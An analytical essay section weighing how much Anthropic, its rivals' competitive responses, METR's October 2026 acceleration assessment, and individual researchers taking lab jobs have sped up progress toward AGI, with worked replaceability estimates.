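### Who owns and controls Anthropic now

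Amazon and Google now hold the large outside stakes. In its preliminary filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company afterwards and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation, those stakes are worth about $220 billion and $205 billion. Most of the money that Tallinn hoped to displace did eventually come in, though later and at a much higher price.

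Like FTX before them, the two companies generally have no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

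This arrangement limits worried investors as well as those who care only about profit. In the April 2026 interview, Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a very capable model. Tallinn, who had praised the delay as the first serious sign that a lab could restrain itself, answered that he had played no direct part in it and that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew.

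## Anthropic's effect on its rivals

Anthropic can speed up AI by building better models or finding better methods before anyone else does. Its rivals may also work faster because they fear falling behind it. This race effect needs a separate estimate because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being ahead. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had no product on the market, but rumours about its models may have changed OpenAI's plans.

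A strong competitor can push other labs to release a model before they have finished testing it. Its success can also help them raise money by showing investors that there is a market. Or it can lead them to move researchers onto whatever the competitor does well. Only some of these effects bring AGI closer. Skipping a month of safety tests, for example, makes a product riskier but doesn't necessarily speed up work on the next model.

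### An estimate of three to five months

One of the few attempts to put a number on this effect comes from the discussion under Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Karnofsky recommended four kinds of work, including "successful-but-careful AI projects", and acknowledged that many of his readers thought such projects did more harm than good. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, the obvious example, because he was married to its president.

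A critic replied that a second lab at the frontier makes the leading one "feel the heat". He guessed that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. He attributed most of that to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he thought OpenAI had probably released earlier because of Anthropic. He also credited Anthropic's existence with two significant product features, one still to come. Without that pressure, he argued, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer after ChatGPT and sold GPT-4 without plugins, which connect the model to other services, or the code interpreter, which lets it run programs. He also expected OpenAI to need an impressive answer to Claude's new ability to read 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, at once.

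Speeding up AI progress by three to five months would be a large effect for a company that had raised about $700 million by the end of 2022. If the field's input doubles every year, a gain of that size requires a permanent 19 to 33 percent rise in the whole field's input, so nearly all of it would have to come from how other labs responded to Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic hurry ChatGPT?

There is some evidence that Anthropic sped up OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* summarises an account in which competitive pressure and rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to release its own in haste. One person quoted in a feature carried by Inside Retail remembers a sudden change: "we got to ship this in two weeks". According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees worried that OpenAI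 was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman went ahead, partly because he hoped to beat a competitor to market.

These accounts rely on the memories of insiders, some of whom may be sources for more than one account. They make it fairly likely that Anthropic affected ChatGPT's release date, but they don't establish when it would otherwise have come out.

The best clue to that is a debate among OpenAI's staff. *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that some wanted to wait and build the chatbot on GPT-4, which was already in development. Others considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4 and released it on the same date, the chatbot would have come out about three and a half months later. So even if Anthropic caused the entire difference, the timing of ChatGPT's release supports only the low end of the critic's range,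 and only if AGI moves forward as much as the chatbot did.

Another rival might have had the same effect. In October 2022 Altman was already thinking about how to get ahead of Stability AI, and DeepMind had described its chatbot Sparrow the month before. It is also unclear what Anthropic's founders would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had wanted to delay the release of GPT-3, so he might have argued for a delay again.

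Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper that contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. But if the rumours did hurry OpenAI, Anthropic contributed to the race without releasing anything. To avoid this effect, a lab has to keep its unreleased work secret, which is hard when its staff know its rivals' staff.

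The evidence for the rest of the critic's estimate is weaker. OpenAI was already developing a code interpreter and web browsing for GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic may have affected when OpenAI released such features, but is unlikely to be why they existed. These accounts also don't show that OpenAI released GPT-4 itself any earlier. Karnofsky interpreted the press reports to mean that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have come out at the same time anyway.

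### From an earlier product to earlier AGI

Karnofsky mainly objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring AGI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued. The companies that mattered most were already active and had enough money to work at close to full speed until GPT-4 came out.

Karnofsky described two ways ChatGPT's release might have affected investment. In one, ChatGPT created so much excitement that only time limited how fast money and people could enter the field, so an earlier release meant an earlier boom. In the other, investment depends on how capable the best visible AI is, so GPT-4 would have attracted the same money on the same date and the timing of ChatGPT would hardly have mattered. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between, and that revenue and progress in image generation also mattered.

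Paul Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Oliver Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic's estimate for Anthropic's influence on two releases, three to five months (13 to 22 weeks), is therefore larger than Christiano's for ChatGPT's entire effect and similar to or somewhat larger than Habryka's. If Anthropic deserves half the credit for ChatGPT's timing, its share is half a week to two weeks using Christiano's estimate and four to eight weeks using Habryka's. Even these shares are probably too high, because OpenAI would have released a chatbot eventually.

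The critic thought his figure was, if anything, too low. He argued that an earlier product brings earlier investment, more demand for chips, more talent and AI that helps build better AI, so he expected a product that came *N* months early to bring AGI forward by more than *N* months. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect this, because nearly all of these things would have happened before AGI anyway, and if each happened three months sooner, AGI would come three months sooner.

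Karnofsky's argument is stronger, because a head start doesn't compound. The critic would be right only if the early release permanently raised the growth rate, for example by drawing in companies that would never have entered otherwise. The critic did suggest something like this when he wrote that one more serious competitor shows others that competing is possible.

They also disagreed about regulation. Karnofsky argued that ChatGPT's earlier release alerted policymakers earlier, which offsets some of the harm for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. The critic answered that a careful lab has to attract investors and staff, so it can't push too hard for a slowdown and ends up opposing rules that would cause one. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since large companies in other industries have often supported rules that slowed them down.

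In his reply, Karnofsky said he had been considerably more negative about careful labs in mid-2022, because he feared this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more competitor could do little further damage. He may be right about 2023, but his argument doesn't cover Anthropic's earlier effect. If Anthropic helped to bring on ChatGPT, it is partly responsible for the situation in which its later effect looked small.

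### How crowded the frontier is

Much of the dispute is about the number of competitors. Karnofsky assumed there were many, so that every lab would be under plenty of pressure whatever Anthropic did. The critic replied that in mid-2023 no other company had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a lab wants two more months to test a model, and each rival has a one-in-three chance of releasing something comparable in that time. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one of them gets there first is

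1 − (2/3)^*n*,

and another rival raises it by (1/3)(2/3)^*n*.

| Rivals already there | Chance of losing the lead | Chance with one more rival | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 33.3 percent | 33.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 percent | 55.6 percent | 22.2 |
| 2 | 55.6 percent | 70.4 percent | 14.8 |
| 10 | 98.3 percent | 98.8 percent | 0.6 |

The critic's description of 2023 fits the top row, and Karnofsky's fits the bottom one. Google has since returned to the frontier, so OpenAI's situation is now closest to the second row. With these made-up odds, Anthropic still adds a good deal to the pressure. But an extra rival changes nothing if a lab ignores the risk of being overtaken, or if one rival is already enough to make it move as fast as it can.

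### Competing at the frontier since 2024

For a while, Anthropic seemed to have a policy that would limit its effect on the race. After talking with Amodei, Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern Branwen both had the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for research but would not be the first to release anything that advanced the frontier. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a formal commitment. It did not last past March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said was ahead of its competitors' models.

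Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed direction because of the other. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its equivalent, Codex.

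The second case could matter more for AGI than an early chatbot did, because AI researchers use programming tools to build the next models. If competition from Claude Code made Codex better sooner, it probably also sped up OpenAI's research. But the resources OpenAI put into Codex came from elsewhere in the company, and whatever they would have produced there has to be subtracted from the gain.

Competition has also affected AI companies' revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. More revenue pays for more computing power. But many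 of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google if Claude had not existed, so the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth rates greatly overstates what Anthropic added.

### METR's assessment

The most detailed evidence about Anthropic's own pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

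Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

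METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

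Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. If methods contribute growth at a rate *s* and compute at a rate *h*, doubling the total while compute keeps its old rate requires methods to improve at

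2(*s* + *h*) − *h* = 2*s* + *h*.

That is three times the old rate if *s* and *h* are equal, and 2.5 times if *s* is twice *h*. Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

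It also matters whether the acceleration is a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

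Outsiders can't settle this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions may reduce its effect on rivals, but they can still learn from the published conclusion that using AI for research is worthwhile, much as OpenAI's competitors learned from GPT-3 that scale was.

None of this measures what would have happened without Anthropic. METR compared the company with its own past. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times, though it suspects that quirks in the scores explain the gap. The rest of the field has sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, an area where Anthropic followed OpenAI.

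Suppose Anthropic would reach AGI in 24 months and OpenAI, the next lab, in 26. If Anthropic shut down and OpenAI kept its pace, AGI would come two months later, whether or not Anthropic had recently doubled its speed. If OpenAI also worked 10 percent more slowly because it had one less rival, it would need nearly 29 months, and the delay would be almost five months. But if Anthropic's researchers moved to OpenAI and made it 10 percent faster, OpenAI would reach AGI in under 24 months, slightly sooner than Anthropic would have. METR measured neither Anthropic's lead nor its rivals' reactions, so its findings can't show which of these scenarios is closest to the truth.

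### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Some of Anthropic's critics now think its effect on the pace of AI is small. One of them wrote that the company's plan to automate AI research brings AGI closer "at least a little", but not that much, because several other companies are already racing each other. The same critic thinks Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably did bring AGI significantly closer, which fits Karnofsky's view that most of the damage was done early.

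The same critic worries more that competition makes labs careless. Few AI companies are at the frontier, so Anthropic is one of only two or three serious competitors to OpenAI. Even a lab that cares nothing about extinction has reasons to delay a product that is insecure or full of bugs, but a close rival makes it more willing to release the product anyway. The critic also fears that a lab openly trying to automate AI research makes the race seem more real to other companies and to governments, which may then join it.

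Others think having a careful company in the lead justifies some extra speed. One defender argues that Anthropic should be judged against a frontier with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and doubts that there would be as much safety testing with Britain's AI Security Institute or as much money for safety research in that case. On this view, evidence that Anthropic sped AI up doesn't prove that it did harm. The defender is still unsure whether the company has been good overall. A more critical commenter gave the average AI company a score of minus 100 for every dollar it spends, and gave Anthropic minus 75. This commenter thinks that more competition makes things worse, but that a superintelligent AI under Anthropic's control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone.

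The case for a careful leader depends on whether the other labs follow it. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The head of a lab far behind the frontier would probably not have got that response. But agreeing in public is easy, and that same month METR's team was at Anthropic collecting the data that showed the company's progress had doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

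In July 2025, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours why he thought the company should not slow down alone. Its rivals would be delighted, he said, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who want to be at the frontier. If he is right about the hiring, much of Anthropic's research would continue elsewhere. But if rivals would be delighted by a slowdown, they must feel some pressure from Anthropic now, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one more competitor makes no difference to them.

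## One person taking a job at a frontier lab

Someone who fears AI and has an offer from a frontier lab can argue, as Tallinn did about his money, that if they turn the job down, another engineer will take it and the lab's next model will come out at about the same time. Effective altruists were using this argument about careers years before most of them thought about AI labs, and some of those who had spread it later warned against relying on it.

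### Sophie and her replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill set out the argument with the example of a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a charity doctor in a poor country, or take a job that pays three times as much and give away two-thirds of her earnings. As a doctor she would save ten lives a week, but if she declined, the charity would hire the next candidate, who might save nine. So by taking the charity job she would save one extra life a week. Her donations are much harder to replace, because whoever took the well-paid job instead of her would probably give away very little.

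MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. She therefore makes nobody worse off by accepting, as long as she does no more damage than her replacement would. He compared her to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

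That condition is hard to meet at an AI lab. A lab hires the applicant it expects to do the work best, so if the work brings dangerous AI closer, the person it hires will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have. Schindler's example therefore applies only to an employee who is willing to do the job badly.

When MacAskill added up the case for donating, he assumed that half the good Sophie would do as a charity worker would happen without her. That is far less than the nine-tenths in his example, and he did not claim that workers are almost entirely replaceable. He also noted that replacement can be considerably more complex than he had described. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already examined one complication, that whoever replaces a worker leaves another job open, which someone else has to fill.

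80,000 Hours used the replaceability argument in its early career advice. It sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact typically made almost no difference, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In 2015 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He apologised, partly because he feared that the argument had put people off jobs at organisations doing a lot of good.

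He still accepted that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but he argued that nobody knows how much smaller, and that even half of a large harm would be large. The lab may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and then the work doesn't get done. The person it chose may be much better than the runner-up, since employers often say they struggle to hire. The runner-up also goes to work somewhere else.

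### Where the runner-up goes

The third of these reasons can change the answer completely. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The next-best candidate goes to a second charity, and the developer that charity would have hired goes to a third, so each charity gets someone slightly better than it would have had.

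Suppose three AI labs each have one opening, and the available researchers would get 90, 80 and 70 units of work done a year. A newcomer who can do 100 joins the first lab, and everyone else moves down one place. The labs now get 100, 90 and 80, and the weakest researcher leaves AI. Each lab gains 10 units, so the field gains 30. The first lab might call its new hire 90 percent replaceable, but across the field only 70 percent of the newcomer's work would have happened anyway.

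Now suppose that only the first two researchers were available, so the third lab's post would have stayed empty without the newcomer. The newcomer's arrival means that post is filled, so the field gains the full 100 units, even though the lab that hired the newcomer still gains only 10.

So a long list of applicants at one lab is weak evidence that a worker changes little. The worker's effect depends on whether the last person in the chain of displaced applicants leaves the field or fills a vacancy. The same problem came up with investors who find a funding round full and put their money into another AI company. A full account would also subtract what the newcomer would have done instead, which matters if the alternative was AI safety work at a nonprofit.

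### An illustrative hour

How much time does one ordinary researcher save? The following inputs are all assumptions:

- **Size of the field:** the researcher is one of 3,000 people doing comparable work.
- **Length of stay:** three years.
- **Effect of more staff:** 1 percent more researchers raise the field's output by 0.4 percent, because computing power also limits how much they can do.
- **Replacement:** 30 percent of the researcher's work would not otherwise have happened, as in the first example above.

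Three years is about 26,300 hours, and the researcher's share of that is 8.8 hours. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 3.5 hours, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives 1.05 hours. After three years, the field is about one hour ahead of where it would have been.

For someone 50 times as productive, the same inputs give 53 hours, or a little over two days. But the last assumption hardly fits such a person. If the lab could only have hired an ordinary researcher instead, 98 percent of this person's work would not have happened, and the gain is about a week.

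The one-hour speedup may also shrink by the time the field reaches AGI. If progress depends on the total research done so far, and the field is doing ten times as much research a year by then, the researcher's contribution brings AGI forward by only about six minutes. If the pace of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is, the speedup stays at one hour.

### Better inputs

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 around the end of that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026.

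The effect of extra staff is harder to estimate. Cotra's calculation about Anthropic assumed that labour and computing power might matter equally, so 1 percent more staff would raise output by about 0.5 percent. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure, since Mowshowitz reports that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, or $160 million for each of its 5,000 employees.

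Suppose Anthropic spreads this over eight years and each employee costs it $1 million a year. It would then spend 20 times as much on computing as on staff. In a simple economic model of a company that divides its budget well, a 1 percent increase in an input raises output in proportion to that input's share of spending, so 1 percent more staff would raise output by only about 0.05 percent. That is probably too low for research, because much of the computing power will serve customers and the company will hire more people.

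The table keeps the assumptions of a three-year stay and 30 percent of the work not otherwise done:

| Workforce | Number | Output gained from 1 percent more staff | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed number of comparable researchers | 3,000 | 0.4 percent | 63 minutes |
| The same, with Cotra's assumption | 3,000 | 0.5 percent | 79 minutes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 | 460 | 0.5 percent | 8.6 hours |
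| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2023 | 1,070 | 0.5 percent | 3.7 hours |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 5,000 | 0.5 percent | 47 minutes |
| Anthropic, mid-2026, weighted by spending | 5,000 | 0.05 percent | 5 minutes |

The company figures understate each researcher's share because they include salespeople and lawyers, but they also overstate it because they leave out Google and every other lab. The 2023 rows also exaggerate the gain, because both companies grew several times over during the three years a new employee might have stayed. Still, joining one of these labs early in 2023 probably mattered several times as much as joining in 2026.

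AI tools don't automatically change this. If every researcher becomes 12 times as productive, each one's share of the total stays the same. That could change if AI did most of the research by itself and a few people decided what it should work on. Each of those people would then have a share far larger than one part in 3,000.

### What researchers' pay measures

Labs act as if their best researchers are hard to replace. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect offers that large. But even a few such offers are hard to explain if the next candidate would do just as well.

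One outsider estimates that Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Safety jobs pay well too. A 2026 listing on the *Opportunities Board*, a site for jobs that effective altruists consider valuable, gives a salary of $325,000 for a job forecasting catastrophic risks at OpenAI.

Very high pay can reflect a small difference in skill in a very valuable job. Suppose a researcher decides how a lab uses $10 billion worth of computing power. If they make it only 1 percent more useful than the runner-up for the job would, they are worth an extra $100 million to the lab. So a $100 million offer doesn't mean that the person is about 180 times as productive as a mid-level colleague.

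Pay also measures what a person is worth to one company. If Meta hires a researcher away from OpenAI, the field has as many researchers as before. Meta may pay a very high salary because the move strengthens it and weakens a rival, and because the new employee may attract colleagues or reassure investors. But AI as a whole speeds up only if the researcher gets more done at Meta than at OpenAI.

Much of what employees earn comes from shares, whose value depends on the whole company. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, according to Sacra. Spread evenly over 5,000 people, that is at least $1 million each, though early employees presumably held far more than recent ones. Someone who joined in 2021 became rich largely because investors came to value Anthropic more highly, so their wealth is a poor measure of how much they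 sped up its research.

High pay is better evidence about vacancies. When labs raise salaries and still hire as fast as they can, a person who joins probably adds to the total amount of work instead of taking a job someone else would have filled. By this reasoning, 30 percent may be too low.

### Safety, capabilities and support jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says that some jobs at a lab are more likely to speed up AI than others, a difference the calculation has so far left out. 80,000 Hours revised this advice heavily in 2024, after surveying people it regards as experts, and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated".

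According to the article, making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power would probably speed up the arrival of very capable AI the most. Better algorithms and better data may also matter a lot. Fine-tuning finished models and building products should matter less, although a good product brings in investment that pays for the next model. Learning from human feedback shows how much can depend on fine-tuning. The article advises people who worry about AI to avoid all of these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal.

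It gives the same advice about sales, marketing, fundraising, recruitment and operations. Staff in these jobs don't improve the models themselves, but they help the company grow. A recruiter who fills ten research posts that would otherwise have stayed empty might speed up AI more than any one of the ten researchers does.

80,000 Hours most recommends jobs in safety research, policies for releasing models carefully, and information security. Some of this work also speeds up AI, because a model that does what people want is more useful, but the organisation thinks the work often does more to lower the risk. It guesses that information security jobs do good however responsible the company is, because they make powerful models harder to steal and misuse.

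80,000 Hours now rejects the argument that a harmful job is excusable because someone else would otherwise take it. It cites high salaries and fast hiring as signs that labs are short of talent, and says that replacement is usually too hard to model to matter much in the decision. It also says there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it.

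A footnote quotes an anonymous adviser who disagreed. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher added about one part in 6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person learned in a capabilities job was worth more than that. Using one in 6,000 in the one-hour calculation, with its other assumptions unchanged, gives about half an hour. The adviser said the argument does not hold for large labs or funders. 80,000 Hours does not reject the argument completely, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical behaviour.

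The organisation used to be more open to capabilities work. In 2023 it wrote that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful, and its job board listed some jobs at AI labs that had little to do with safety. In mid-2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI and accused it of neglecting their work, the job board limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. The head of the job board now says it does not list capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

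80,000 Hours says that it endorses the jobs it lists, not the employers, and that it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good. Reviewers normally spend less than a minute on a familiar kind of job. The head of its job board has also said that he wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else, which rules out the petrochemical job. Nor would he list one that a reader would have to do badly in order to do good, as Schindler did.

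### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for nearly seven years, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He would help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave.

He thought he might be unusually well suited to the job, which is a reason to expect that he would make a difference. He did not argue that someone else would do it if he refused. He also wanted to see how a frontier lab works, after years of writing about such labs from the outside.

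Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought a wiser world would not let Anthropic or any other company build superintelligence with present knowledge. In his view, the only good excuse for trying was that somebody else might build it anyway. He accepted that Anthropic adds to the race and probably brings dangerous AI closer. Still, he preferred an industry with Anthropic to one without it, because the company could share evidence of danger, set an example for other labs and support regulation.

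He didn't think this settled the matter. He wrote that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he knew people doing good safety work at companies he trusted less than Anthropic. 80,000 Hours uses similar reasoning for its job board.

Carlsmith also gave several reasons against his choice. Most of the danger may come from AI that ignores its instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he would add to that concentration. His colleagues and his shares might bias him, and the public might take his move as approval of everything the company does. One reader said the essay sounded like a complete case for not working at Anthropic, and thought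 Carlsmith could do more good by working towards an international treaty to restrain all the labs.

His decision is very difficult to evaluate with a calculation like the one above. He might speed up AI by less than an hour, because his job isn't to make models more capable. Whether it was a good decision depends mostly on how much he improves Claude's behaviour and what he would have done elsewhere.

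### Objections to safety jobs at labs

Rogero answers the general question more firmly in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025). He says that when software engineers ask him whether to take a job at a frontier lab, he always says no, even if they plan to work on safety.

He thinks that most safety work at labs helps them keep building larger models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hard problems. Human feedback made chatbots easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can become targets that engineers train models to reach. Research into how neural networks work may show how to make them more efficient. Employees can't count on keeping such results from colleagues working to make the next model more powerful.

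Rogero also considers the claim that it is better for a cautious person to have the job than a careless one. He grants that a cautious engineer might speed up AI no more than whoever would otherwise have the job. But he doesn't want anyone to have a job where humanity's future could depend on their not being too good at it. He also doubts that the cautious engineer would make the lab much safer, and thinks that people who see no other way to help have given up on government regulation too early.

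A participant in the discussion of his essay suggested a way to weigh the two effects. Suppose a lab has a 20 percent chance of learning to control superintelligent AI, and nonprofit researchers have an 80 percent chance if they get enough time. A new employee raises the lab's chance by 0.01 percent of its value. The employee still does net harm if their work speeds up AI enough to cut the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 percent of its value, because that chance is four times as large as the lab's.

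If AGI is ten years away, the one-hour figure is about 0.0012 percent of the remaining time. If the nonprofits' chance falls in the same proportion, the new employee passes this test, with the harm at about half the limit. Someone 50 times as productive, who shortens the nonprofits' time by two days, fails by a factor of 24 unless their safety work is also much more valuable than average. But the 0.01 percent was only an example, and nobody knows how much a typical safety researcher adds.

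Other critics doubt that safety jobs at the labs do much for safety. During the 2024 dispute over the job board, one guessed that a "safety" post at OpenAI had a 55 percent chance of having much to do with preventing catastrophe, and a 25 percent chance of preventing more harm than it caused. Another said that managers rarely need to order a safety researcher to work on capabilities, because they can keep suggesting projects that might serve both purposes, and a new employee can refuse only so many times. This critic had a friend who joined OpenAI after careful thought and believed the work was good. A few months after leaving, the friend was shocked by problems that had seemed minor at the time.

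A safety researcher replied that most people hired to work on catastrophic risks had not ended up in other jobs against their will, and that OpenAI had published real safety research. This answers the charge of mislabelling fairly well, but not the complaint about approval. A respected researcher who joins a lab can make it look more responsible, even if their own work is excellent. That makes it easier for the lab to hire other worried people, including some who will work on capabilities.

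### When hundreds make the same choice

The replacement argument gets weaker as more people use it. Suppose a lab's four best applicants for a post would do 100, 97, 95 and 70 units of work, and the first three fear AI. The lab loses 3 units if only the best one refuses, but 30 if all three do. Each of the three can truthfully say that their own decision hardly matters, just as each safety-minded investor could in an oversubscribed funding round.

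Suppose that 300 of the field's 3,000 researchers are worried about AI and that all of them stay away for three years. If the labs still replace 70 percent of their work, the field falls behind by about 13 days, roughly 300 times the effect of one person. The labs would probably replace less than that, because some of the people who would have filled in for each researcher are also in the group. The delay would be 27 days if the labs could replace only 40 percent of the work, and 45 days if they could replace none of it.

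All of these estimates are far below Greenblatt's guess that effective altruists at OpenAI sped up AI by six months to three years. It would take more than 4,000 ordinary employees, each speeding up AI by an hour, to reach six months. His guess makes sense only if a few of the effective altruists had an enormous effect, or if they joined early enough to change what the whole company did.

Employees can also do things together that none of them could do alone. Altman regained control of OpenAI in 2023 after most of its employees threatened to leave, whereas one engineer's threat would have had no effect. Workers who feared AI could in principle use the same power to delay a model, if enough of them were at the same lab and ready to act together. This is an argument for joining a lab as well as for staying away, since worried employees who never used their power would only make the lab faster.

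Anyone who advises many people is closer to choosing for a group than for one person. When 80,000 Hours decides whether to recommend a kind of job, it can't assume that if a reader turns the job down, the next candidate will take it, because that candidate may have read the same advice.

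## Estimates for the movement as a whole

Each case so far removes one investment, team or employee and leaves the rest of the movement in place, which can hide a large effect. GPT-3 may be an example. The first model that clearly matched it came from DeepMind, which owed its start partly to the same circle of people. Removing the whole movement might therefore remove both labs, whereas removing only OpenAI leaves DeepMind to catch up.

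Estimates for the whole movement compare actual AI progress with what would have happened without any of its money, staff or ideas. The ideas had the widest reach because they also influenced people who never joined, such as Thiel and Musk.

### Two large claims

On February 3, 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

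Altman ranked people without estimating how much any of them sped up AGI. If no single person matters much, Yudkowsky could come first and still have brought AGI forward by only a few months. Altman was also responding to a critic, since Yudkowsky had been blaming people like him for what Yudkowsky saw as humanity's coming end.

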